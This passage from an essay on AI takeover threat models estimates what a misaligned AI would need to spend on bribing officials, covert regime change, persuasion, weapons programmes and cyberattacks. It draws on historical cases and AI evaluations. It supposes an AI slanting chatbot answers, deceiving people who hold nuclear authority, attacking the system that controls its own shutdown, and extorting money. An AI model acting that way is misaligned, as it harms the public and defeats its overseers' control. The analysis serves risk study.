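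Yet Montesinos had started with very little. He was a disgraced army officer turned lawyer for drug dealers, and he gained power by making himself useful to a new president who had no party and few contacts in the army. This is a more worrying precedent for AI than the bribes, because an AI that became indispensable to a head of government might influence how the state used its money and police without having any money of its own.

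### What Odebrecht's bribes bought

Private companies pay bribes without state backing. In the best-documented case, which is also one of the largest, the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht paid about $788 million to officials, their representatives and political parties in twelve countries between 2001 and 2016. According to the US Department of Justice's *Odebrecht and Braskem Plead Guilty*, the company ran a special department for bribery with its own secret budget and communications system.

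Campos, Engel and colleagues (2021) found in *The Ways of Corruption in Infrastructure* that Odebrecht made about $3 in net profit for every $1 it paid in bribes. It bribed about 600 politicians and officials in Latin America. Prosecutors said it paid $6 million to the head of the committee that chose the builder of a reservoir in Ecuador. Bribes also helped it raise its prices later. In eight countries outside Brazil, costs rose after renegotiation by an average of 71 percent on projects with bribes and 6 percent on projects without them.

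These bribes won Odebrecht contracts but did not give it control over the officials involved. According to Brazil's lead prosecutor, the case implicated almost a third of the country's senators, but Odebrecht did not direct them as Montesinos directed his members of Congress. An official can sell only the powers that come with the job. After a regional governor in Peru had taken $4 million, Odebrecht asked him to raise the official cost estimate for a road. He replied that the finance ministry would never agree, and could only promise a better price later.

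An AI might buy a building permit or a favourable contract for a few million dollars if it could find a corrupt official with the right powers. That could make another route to takeover cheaper. To gain control of a government this way, it would have to bribe many officials with complementary powers and keep them all obedient.

### How bribes expose the person who pays them

Every bribe creates a witness who can expose it. In September 2000 an opposition politician released a videotape of Montesinos paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's own bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. A small cable channel that Montesinos had never bribed was the first to broadcast it, and the government collapsed soon afterwards. After its bribery was exposed, Odebrecht agreed to pay at least $2.6 billion in penalties, more than three times what it had spent on bribes, and a Brazilian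 court sentenced its chief executive to 19 years in prison.

However, exposure took years. Montesinos held power for about ten years, and police arrested Odebrecht's chief executive about 14 years after the bribes began. An AI that needed corrupt officials for only a year or two might finish before anyone talked. The famous cases may also make bribery look riskier than it is, because researchers can study only the schemes that somebody discovered.

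Exposure also doesn't always bring down the person responsible. McMillan and Zoido compare Peru with Ukraine, where recordings released in 2000 captured President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to manipulate an election. Thousands protested, but he stayed in office, protected by the police and army. An AI exposed for bribery would probably be more vulnerable, because its developer could switch it off unless it had already secured machines elsewhere.

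Montesinos kept such dangerous records partly to control the people he paid. If they betrayed him, he could use the records to ruin them, but he would ruin himself too. An AI would not need a bookkeeper who might steal its accounts, but it would find it just as hard to enforce an illegal bargain. It could pay officials monthly, as Montesinos did, so that anyone who stopped cooperating would lose future income. It would then need a steady supply of money for as long as it needed their cooperation.

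### What it has cost to change a government

The cheapest changes of government on record appear to have cost very little. Declassified histories and Senate investigators give these figures for three American covert operations during the Cold War.

| Country | Money | Rough value today | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1953 | $1 million approved | $12 million | The prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, fell in August |
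| Guatemala, 1954 | $2.7 million budgeted | $33 million | President Jacobo Árbenz resigned in June |
| Chile, 1970 to 1973 | $8 million spent | $60 million | The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende |

By this measure, the covert operation in Iran cost about half as much as the AI groups spent on the Bores primary. But these sums leave out part of what it costs to change a government.

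The figure for Iran comes from a history that Donald Wilber, who helped plan the operation, wrote for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1954. He also records that the agency gave the new government $5 million within days of the coup, five times the sum approved for removing the old one. The United States had Britain's help too, and the shah, Iran's monarch, signed the decree dismissing Mossadegh.

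The rebel force in Guatemala had only about 480 men, according to the history Nick Cullather wrote for the CIA in the 1990s. It could not have beaten the Guatemalan army. The army's officers stopped supporting Árbenz largely because they feared the United States would invade if the rebels lost. The $2.7 million did not include the cost of the American armed forces, but the money would have achieved little without them.

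The money spent in Chile may not have caused the coup. The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies, reported in 1975 that the $8 million went mainly to opposition parties and the press. It found no hard evidence that the United States had directly assisted the coup. In 1970 President Nixon had made $10 million available to stop Allende from taking office, but that attempt failed.

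Failures like this one are easy to forget, but they raise the average cost of a success. *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018) counts 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, of which about 39 percent succeeded. If each attempt cost $30 million at today's prices, the average cost per success would be about $77 million. An AI with no state behind it would presumably succeed less often. With a 5 percent chance each time, the average would rise to $600 million, and there would be about 19 failures for every success. The AI might not survive the first investigation into its activities, whereas the United States could fail dozens of times and remain a superpower.

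O'Rourke's count also sets a lower bar for success than a takeover requires. The United States wanted a friendlier government in one country, and it did not gain lasting control even over the governments it helped to install. Iran's government stayed friendly for about 25 years, until a revolution replaced it with a hostile one.

The superpower that spent these sums could also rely on its embassies, its alliances and other countries' fear of its army. An AI working for an intelligence agency, or one that had won over the agency's leaders, could benefit from the same advantages and might need only a similar sum. An AI acting alone would lack them and need far more money.

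### Whether persuasion could replace money

An AI might need less money for politics if it could persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, first published in June) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. Online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

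The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except for the ordinary online workers, of whom the top tenth received £10. The AI still changed people's ratings more than any group of humans did.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the scale |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 workers | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
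| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each study, was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it. The lead disappeared only when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants were poor at noticing false claims.

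The AI also persuaded people to give more money in another experiment, where participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, people who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. These are points on a scale of agreement, not shares of the vote or percentages of people who changed sides.

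Producing AI persuasion costs far less than getting people to listen to it. In a typical conversation the AI wrote fewer than 2,000 words, which costs two or three cents at $10 per million tokens. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. Participants also received about £12 an hour, or £2.80 per conversation. A million such conversations with the AI would cost well under £100,000 in computing and £2.8 million in payments to participants. Without payment, few people would spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a stranger about policy.

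An AI that already runs a popular chatbot would not have to pay for an audience. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. If a misaligned AI slanted its answers, it would reach more people than most campaigns can afford to, and it could repeat its message before the effect wore off. However, the developer would have records of the conversations, and outsiders could check for a slant by asking the chatbot the same questions.

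This study is weaker evidence about the small groups whose cooperation could matter most to a takeover, such as officials, officers and engineers, because its participants were strangers to the AI and had little at stake. An official deciding whether to hand over a power station would have colleagues to consult and a career to lose, and might want a bribe as well as an argument. But an official who relies on an AI assistant every day may come to trust it more than a stranger would. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or add up.

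## What weapons of mass destruction programmes have cost

An AI that could not buy or persuade a government might try to threaten or destroy it, and in stories of AI takeover it often does so with a nuclear or biological weapon. Several governments and one wealthy cult have run programmes to make such weapons, and we have estimates of what most of them spent and achieved.

### Six programmes

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) compares five biological weapons programmes, drawing partly on interviews with people who had worked in them. It concludes that such programmes are slow and expensive, and rarely achieve as much as their budgets would suggest. The table covers these five programmes and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

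| Programme | Duration | Spending at the time | Rough value today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 to 1946 | $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 | $30 billion to $50 billion | Four atomic devices, three of them detonated |
| Soviet Union, biological | About 1928 to 1992 | $35 billion | $80 billion to $100 billion | Large stocks of natural agents, but only exploratory work on engineered ones |
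| United States, biological | 27 years, ending in 1969 | $700 million | $6 billion to $9 billion | A small arsenal |
| Iraq, biological | About 20 years, ending in 1991 | Over $80 million in the last five years | $200 million to $240 million | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa, biological | 12 years | Over $30 million | $70 million to $110 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological | 6 years, ending in 1995 | About $10 million | $22 million to $25 million | No known casualties |

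The values in today's money are rough, because most of these programmes spread their spending over many years of rising prices. The Soviet figure is the least certain. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that the programme's documents are still secret and that most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in its civilian branch, who were not cleared to know about the most important decisions. President Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop in 1992, but Zilinskas believes parts of it continue.

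Spending made some difference. Adjusted for inflation, the Soviet Union spent roughly ten times as much as the United States and built far larger stocks. The Soviet programme employed thousands of people at hundreds of sites, while Iraq's employed about a hundred people. But Iraq spent more in five years than South Africa did in twelve, and still had no effective weapon.

### What the atomic bomb's budget paid for

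The Manhattan Project is the clearest success in the table, and money was essential to it. The project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. About 84 percent went to two huge production sites, Oak Ridge and Hanford. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received 4 percent, and other research and development received another 4 percent.

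An AI that did all the work in those last two categories for free would therefore have saved the project only about $144 million. It might also have reduced production costs by predicting which kind of plant would work best, since the project built several kinds at once without knowing. But most of the money went on construction and industrial labour, which copies of an AI could not supply by thinking.

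The Manhattan Project cost $30 billion to $50 billion in today's money, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. That is close to OpenAI's planned spending on computing in 2026, so a private company could now afford it. But *20 Little-Known Facts About the $2 Billion Manhattan Project* (Malone, 2025) notes that the project employed over 129,000 people at its peak, and it also had a wartime government to find land and enforce secrecy. Some much poorer countries have built nuclear weapons since, so a programme can cost less than the first one did, but no private group is known to have built a nuclear weapon.

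### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of what money can achieve without a state. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it grew from a yoga studio in the mid-1980s to about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, with about two dozen properties and offices in three other countries. Estimates of its assets range from $300 million to $1 billion, or about $650 million to $2.2 billion in today's money.

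The cult first tried politics, spending millions of dollars on Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, but it won only a token number of votes. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, then ordered his followers to develop weapons that would hasten the end of the world. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult repeatedly tried to use biological weapons, but these attempts do not appear to have harmed anyone. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

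Aum's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and led to the arrest of Asahara and other leading members. It fell far short of the apocalypse Asahara wanted and gave the cult no power over Japan.

The $10 million that Aum spent on its biological programme was 1 to 3 percent of its estimated assets. Much of its wealth was probably in property, but it could still have spent several times more, so money was not the binding constraint.

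Aum was unusually disorganised, so we should be cautious about generalising from it. Bleek blames its failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and he warns that a later group may be more competent. Aum was also lucky to last as long as it did. Police took samples after neighbours complained about a smell from one of its buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

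Al-Qaeda made a much smaller effort and had no usable weapon of this kind when the American invasion of Afghanistan disrupted its work in 2001. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States that autumn came from someone else. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent them, but he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, he already had the skill and access that Aum had failed to acquire with a large budget.

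After Aum's attacks and the anthrax letters, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No attack on the scale they predicted has happened since.

### Why larger budgets did not help more

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people misjudge biological weapons by thinking of them as a cheaper kind of nuclear weapon. The main obstacle in a nuclear programme comes at the beginning, when it needs material that only large facilities can make. In a biological programme, the main obstacle is knowing how to work with living things, which behave unpredictably.

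Much of this know-how is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. Some of it belongs to a team rather than any one member, and it fades if nobody uses it. A programme can therefore buy equipment and hire qualified people and still fail, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had already argued in the article *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012).

Even in ordinary science, a written account can leave out a lot. Philip Egert mentions a controversial influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four years to carry out, but whose published article was eight pages long (reviewer in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). He also discusses Kathleen Vogel's criticism that analysts concentrate on the technology and neglect the social conditions in which people learn to use it.

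Poor management wasted money too. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning and political interference led scientists to focus on following procedures and sometimes to fake results. The American programme suffered from weak coordination, repeated reorganisation and low priority. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, cites research on the failed nuclear programmes in Iraq and Libya, where scientists who feared their dictators gave them unrealistic reports of progress.

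Secrecy made all these problems worse. People pass on tacit knowledge by working together for a long time, but a secret programme has to limit who meets whom and who knows what. When police arrested three of Aum's leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It also lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

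This explanation fits the five cases well, but the sample is small and would not include a successful programme that nobody discovered. We also cannot rerun the Soviet programme with better managers or less secrecy to see how much difference each would have made.

An AI might avoid some of these failures because its copies could keep complete records and share them immediately, and they would have no dictator to fear. But they might still report false success, and they might get in each other's way, as the agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

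The AI could try to hire people who already had the laboratory skills. At the salaries quoted earlier for software engineers, a hundred specialists would cost $10 million to $20 million a year, which an AI with Aum's assets could easily afford. However, any of them could recognise the purpose of the work and report it, and specialists hired separately would not have learned to work together as a team.

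### Whether AI can replace hands-on skill

An AI that could guide beginners through laboratory work would depend less on specialists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that imitated parts of making a virus. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

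Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. A difference of one person is almost no evidence that either group did better. Both rates were lower than specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted, which was 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it.

The AI may have helped in smaller ways. On one basic task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent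 with anything from a slight disadvantage to more than twice the chance of success.

Participants' opinions of the AI fit the argument about tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in words. The AI group became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The models also gave wrong answers on some of the harder work, and a beginner may not be able to recognise those errors.

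But some tacit knowledge may be easier to acquire than the history of weapons programmes suggests, at least when somebody else provides a working laboratory. Hong and colleagues had expected the basic task to be difficult because people usually learn the skills for it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a large benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The models had no safety filters to block dangerous requests, so refusals probably do not explain the result.

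The trial is well over a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues say that their result is not an estimate of the worst case and does not cover AI with better interfaces or connections to automated equipment. But they also simplified some tasks and supplied the building and materials, so even the few people who finished had not shown that they could run a project of their own. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but weak evidence about what a much more capable AI could do in 2027, particularly if it could direct experienced people.

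Eden raised the same difficulty about biotechnology in general. She asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would still hold for new and more powerful tools, and suggested examining how much skill each tool requires and how often it fails. If automation removes the need for skilled workers, past budgets will be a poor guide to future ones. Programmes could then cost much less, and controls on who may use the equipment would matter more.

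### Why killing people is different from ruling them

A working weapon would let an AI kill people, but would not necessarily give it control. In 2025, the RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon studied the more extreme question of whether AI could kill every human. Vermeer describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for one involving nuclear war, disease or climate change.

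Vermeer and colleagues judged that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all the world's 12,000 or more warheads. They considered a pandemic a plausible cause of extinction, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would be hard to reach. Climate change could make the Earth uninhabitable only if the AI secretly organised industrial-scale production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but not impossible.

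The team also identified four things an AI would need to do: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep going without human support. Money might help with the second and third, but none of the four has an obvious price. According to The Sociable's summary, the report found that AI could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

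The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objects that the study set its threshold too high, since conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do whatever it wanted with the survivors.

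A commenter replied that RAND had chosen to study extinction and that the Observatory was changing the subject. That is a fair defence of the study, but it also means RAND's result offers little reassurance about takeover, because a weapon that could never kill everyone might still frighten a government into giving in.

However, Germany needed more than the bombing of Rotterdam to subdue the Netherlands. Its army had already invaded and could occupy the country once the fighting stopped, so counting only the deaths in the bombing leaves out the cost of the army. The occupation also lasted only five years, because Germany's enemies were still fighting. An AI with a terrible weapon but no means of enforcing its orders would be in a much weaker position than Germany, and its threats would give every government a reason to look for the machines it ran on.

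The United States had similar trouble using nuclear weapons to gain control. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it did not prevent communist governments from taking power across Eastern Europe. Japan surrendered after two atomic attacks, but also after years of conventional war. By Brookings' figures, the Manhattan Project made up less than 1 percent of the Second World War's cost to the United States.

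Killing very many people could make a takeover harder if they included those who keep the AI's electricity and computers working. A threat might serve the AI better than an attack, but the AI would have to convince people that it could carry out the threat and would leave them alone if they obeyed.

An AI might also avoid the cost of a weapons programme by using weapons that a state already has. The Existential Risk Observatory notes that the RAND report took seriously both the danger of an AI deceiving the people who have authority over nuclear weapons and the danger of it gaining unauthorised control of the systems themselves. We could not then estimate the AI's costs from the budgets in the table. As with the insiders in the invented example, its chances would depend on how many people had to approve a launch, and whether they checked what they were told with someone the AI could not imitate.

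## How much damage cheap attacks have done

Most of the biological weapons programmes in the previous section cost millions or billions of dollars and achieved little. Other attackers have done enormous harm on much smaller budgets, which might suggest that an AI could take over cheaply too.

The damage ratio measures how much harm an attacker does for its money:

damage ratio = loss the attack causes ÷ what the attacker spent

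An attack that costs $1 million and does $10 billion of harm has a damage ratio of 10,000. The harm can include direct losses, such as lives, buildings and production, and response costs, which are what the victim spends afterwards on repairs, better defences or retaliation. Separating the two is useful because the victim has some choice about how to respond.

### The attacks of 11 September 2001

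The September 11 plotters spent between $400,000 and $500,000, according to *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, by the staff of the 9/11 Commission. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. In *Measuring the Effects of the September 11 Attack on New York City*, Bram, Orr and Rapaport (2002) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that the attacks had cost the city $33 billion to $36 billion by June 2002. Their estimate covers property damage and clean-up, lost wages, and what the dead would have earned in their lifetimes. That is 66,000 to 90,000 times what the plotters spent, without counting the damage to the Pentagon.

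The response cost far more. At the $2.3 trillion given earlier, the American war in Afghanistan alone cost about 5 million times as much as carrying out the attacks. But the United States decided to fight that war and to stay for 20 years. Al-Qaeda also lost its refuge in the invasion, so it would be odd to treat the whole sum as a measure of the group's success.

A lack of money did not limit al-Qaeda. Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the 9/11 Commission's staff, who put the group's budget at $30 million a year and thought it could easily have replaced any source of funds it lost. The 9/11 plot cost less than 2 percent of that, and the hijackers returned about $26,000 unspent just before the attacks. About $300,000 had passed through their American bank accounts without arousing significant suspicion. The staff concluded that the banks' controls had not failed, because they were not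 designed to catch such transactions. Financial obstacles may do little to stop an attack this cheap, whoever pays for it.

### NotPetya and Jaguar Land Rover

Cyberattacks can also do great damage, but we rarely know what the attackers spent. NotPetya, a malicious program that spread around the world in June 2017, disabled computers at many large companies. The British and American governments blamed Russia, which denied it. The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history (Fortune, 2018).

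Estimates of the total loss differ by a factor of 12. Fortune (2017) gives an early figure of $850 million from Cyence, a firm that measures cyber risk for insurers. By the end of that year, companies had disclosed losses of $1.2 billion, according to CFR's *Year in Review*, which adds that the real total was probably much higher. The best-known figure, $10 billion, is a White House estimate that *Wired* published in 2018.

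Much of the loss was the cost of recovering. The shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million, partly on replacing tens of thousands of computers. The drug maker Merck had lost $135 million in sales by October 2017 and spent another $175 million (CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M*).

In late August 2025, hackers attacked the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations, most of them suppliers and dealers. Nearly all the loss came from interrupted operations (Wells, 2025, *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK*). The Centre used public data and talked to JLR's suppliers, but JLR could not comment (Computer Weekly, 2026, *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans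 expansion in US*).

The estimate may be somewhat high. When the Centre published it in October, The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reported that full recovery was not expected until January, but production was back to normal by mid-November. JLR's accounts can't show whether the estimate is too high, because American tariffs, weak sales in China and the end of some older models also reduced its profits that year. JLR attributed £196 million of costs directly to the attack for July to September (JLR, 2025) and another £64 million for the following quarter (JLR, 2026).

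The table uses an illustrative cost of $1 million for each cyberattack. The true costs could be much higher or lower. The dollar values for the British attacks are from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion* (2026).

| Attack | Loss | Attacker's spending | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September, losses in New York | $33 billion to $36 billion | $400,000 to $500,000 | 66,000 to 90,000 |
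| 11 September, war in Afghanistan only | $2.3 trillion | $400,000 to $500,000 | 4.6 million to 5.8 million |
| NotPetya | $850 million to $10 billion | Unknown ($1 million assumed) | 850 to 10,000 |
| JLR | $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion | Unknown ($1 million assumed) | 2,100 to 2,800 |
| Marks & Spencer and Co-op, 2025 | $360 million to $587 million | Unknown ($1 million assumed) | 360 to 587 |

### Why the ratios are too high

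These are some of the most damaging attacks on record, so their ratios are a poor guide to what a typical attacker can expect. *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk* (Mican), by a director at the risk-modelling firm Moody's, explains that attacks rarely spread from a few organisations to thousands, and most incidents lead to small insurance claims.

If each attempt costs A and has a probability p of causing a loss L, the ratio of damage to cost over many attempts is pL/A. If an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover costs $1 million and does $2.5 billion of damage, its ratio is 2,500. But if only one in 100 similar attempts works and the rest do no damage, the ratio for all of them together is 25.

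If money were the only obstacle, we would expect many more attacks like NotPetya. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Computer Weekly that an expected wave of cyberattacks on Western companies after Russia invaded Ukraine had not happened. Russia could have afforded them, so something else must have held it back, such as fear of retaliation or the difficulty of carrying them out.

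The ratios also leave out the cost of maintaining an organisation capable of the attack. The Commission's staff did not count al-Qaeda's training camps, because the camps existed independently of the plot. If we instead count the group's whole budget for two years, $60 million, as the cost of the plot, the ratio for the losses in New York falls to between 550 and 600.

That overstates the cost, since al-Qaeda also spent money on many other things, including support for the Taliban. OODA Loop's *Al Qaeda Finances Down, Panel Says* (2004) reports that al-Qaeda's budget later shrank to as little as a few million dollars a year without a matching fall in its capabilities. An article from the Washington Institute, an American research group, argues that cutting off terrorists' money is still worthwhile, because a network has to recruit, train and pay people even when each attack is cheap. A group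 that loses its income may be able to carry out one more plot, but it will struggle to prepare people for later ones.

A misaligned AI would have a cost advantage, because its developer would already have paid to train it. If the developer also paid for the computing power, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face, the AI might spend nothing, and the ratio of damage to spending would be meaningless.

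Even outside wars, victims' own decisions can account for much of the loss. JLR first shut down all its systems worldwide, and its chief executive later referred to "the production shutdown we initiated". The managers presumably thought that keeping the systems running would be worse, so the hackers still bear much of the responsibility. But the same attack might have done much less damage to a company that could isolate the affected computers and keep its factories open.

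### What AI does to an attacker's costs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network to see whether a model can take it over. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder.

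AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens but did not publish what an attempt cost. We can estimate it in two ways:

- AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives costs for older models on other tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. An attempt cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Doubling these figures gives $20 to $120.
- At the $5 to $10 per million tokens used earlier, 100 million tokens would cost $500 to $1,000.

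The first estimate is probably lower because some attempts end early and many of the tokens are input tokens, which are cheaper. Mythos Preview may also cost more per token than the older models did.

Failed attempts also cost money, so Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the study of older models, recommends measuring the average cost per success. At $20 to $1,000 an attempt, a success on the simulated network would have cost $67 to $3,300 in April and half that in May. A person paid $50 to $100 an hour would cost $1,000 to $2,000 for 20 hours. The AI could therefore have been anywhere from far cheaper than a person to slightly more expensive, though few people have the skill to do the work.

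Spending more on each attempt helps, but with diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. It gives the example of a model going from 5 percent success with 2 million tokens to 30 percent with 50 million. If that trend continued, reaching 60 percent would take almost 50 times as many tokens as reaching 30 percent. A better model may help an attacker more than a bigger budget, since the newer version of Mythos Preview raised the success rate on the simulated network from 30 to 60 percent without a higher token limit.

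The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) note in *Beyond Success Rate* that tests of AI hacking usually measure the best a model can do with a generous budget.

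Setting off an alarm matters especially if the AI plans to keep trying. $100,000 would buy between 100 and 5,000 attempts at $20 to $1,000 each. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that money can be an important barrier for attackers who have few resources, try many targets and do not need to succeed every time. But an AI attempting a takeover might need to get into one particular system, such as the one that controls its own shutdown. Its first failed attempt could alert the defenders, and money for more attempts would then be of little use.

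### What AI does to defenders' costs

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of companies for this purpose, with up to $100 million of free use. One of them, Palo Alto Networks, said that leading models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in less than three weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses reported in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 level.

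Some of that increase may have come from companies suddenly spending so much money on looking for weaknesses. Results were much more modest for curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, where Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. This may be good news for defenders, since it suggests that repeated checking can leave attackers little to find.

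Once a weakness is found, someone still has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, companies would have to make these fixes much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) describes other disadvantages that defenders have. They must protect many weak points while an attacker needs only one, and they have to obey the law. But they may have more money and staff, and the authorities will usually cooperate with them. It is unclear which side gains more from cheaper AI, and the answer probably differs between a software company that can fix its products in a day and a factory with 20-year-old machines.

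### How damage could become power

A high damage ratio shows that causing harm is cheap, but it does not show that gaining control is. The attacks of 11 September have the highest ratio in the table, but they gave al-Qaeda no authority over anyone in the United States. NotPetya stopped production at Merck without giving the attackers any say in how Merck was run. It also infected computers in Russia, so if Russia was responsible, the Russians could not confine the damage to their enemies. Similarly, an attacker who destroys an expensive aircraft with a cheap drone does not gain the use of the aircraft.

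An AI could make money from damage through extortion. If it can collect a share s of the loss it causes or threatens, its income for each dollar spent is s times the damage ratio. With a ratio of 2,500, it would need to collect only 0.04 percent of the loss to recover its costs, and 1 percent would bring in $25 for every dollar spent. Cheap attacks could therefore increase K, the money the AI can raise, and help it pay for a more expensive route to takeover.

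Extortion only works, though, if victims believe that paying will end the harm. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not recover the files, so victims had no reason to pay once this was known. Victims also have to find paying easier than holding out. JLR could afford to wait because it arranged £3.5 billion of extra credit after the attack, including a £1.5 billion loan guaranteed by the British government.

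An AI might instead try to ruin a rival, such as the company that built it. If the AI were 10,000 times poorer than its rival, it would have to destroy 99.99 percent of the rival's wealth to make them equal. Bankrupting a company takes less damage, because a company can fail when it runs out of cash. But its machines and customers would then go to whoever could buy the machines or win over the customers, and an AI without money or human allies would struggle to do either.

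An AI would also have to do damage faster than people could repair it. JLR was making cars at its normal rate about 11 weeks after the attack, and JLR (2026) reported a profit of £458 million before tax and exceptional items for the first three months of 2026. The attack cost less than 0.1% of Britain's annual output. Destroying 10% of annual output would take roughly 160 attacks of that size, which would cost the AI about $160 million at the assumed price of $1 million each. An AI might be able to raise that much, but defenders would have learned from the earlier attacks by the time the later ones came.

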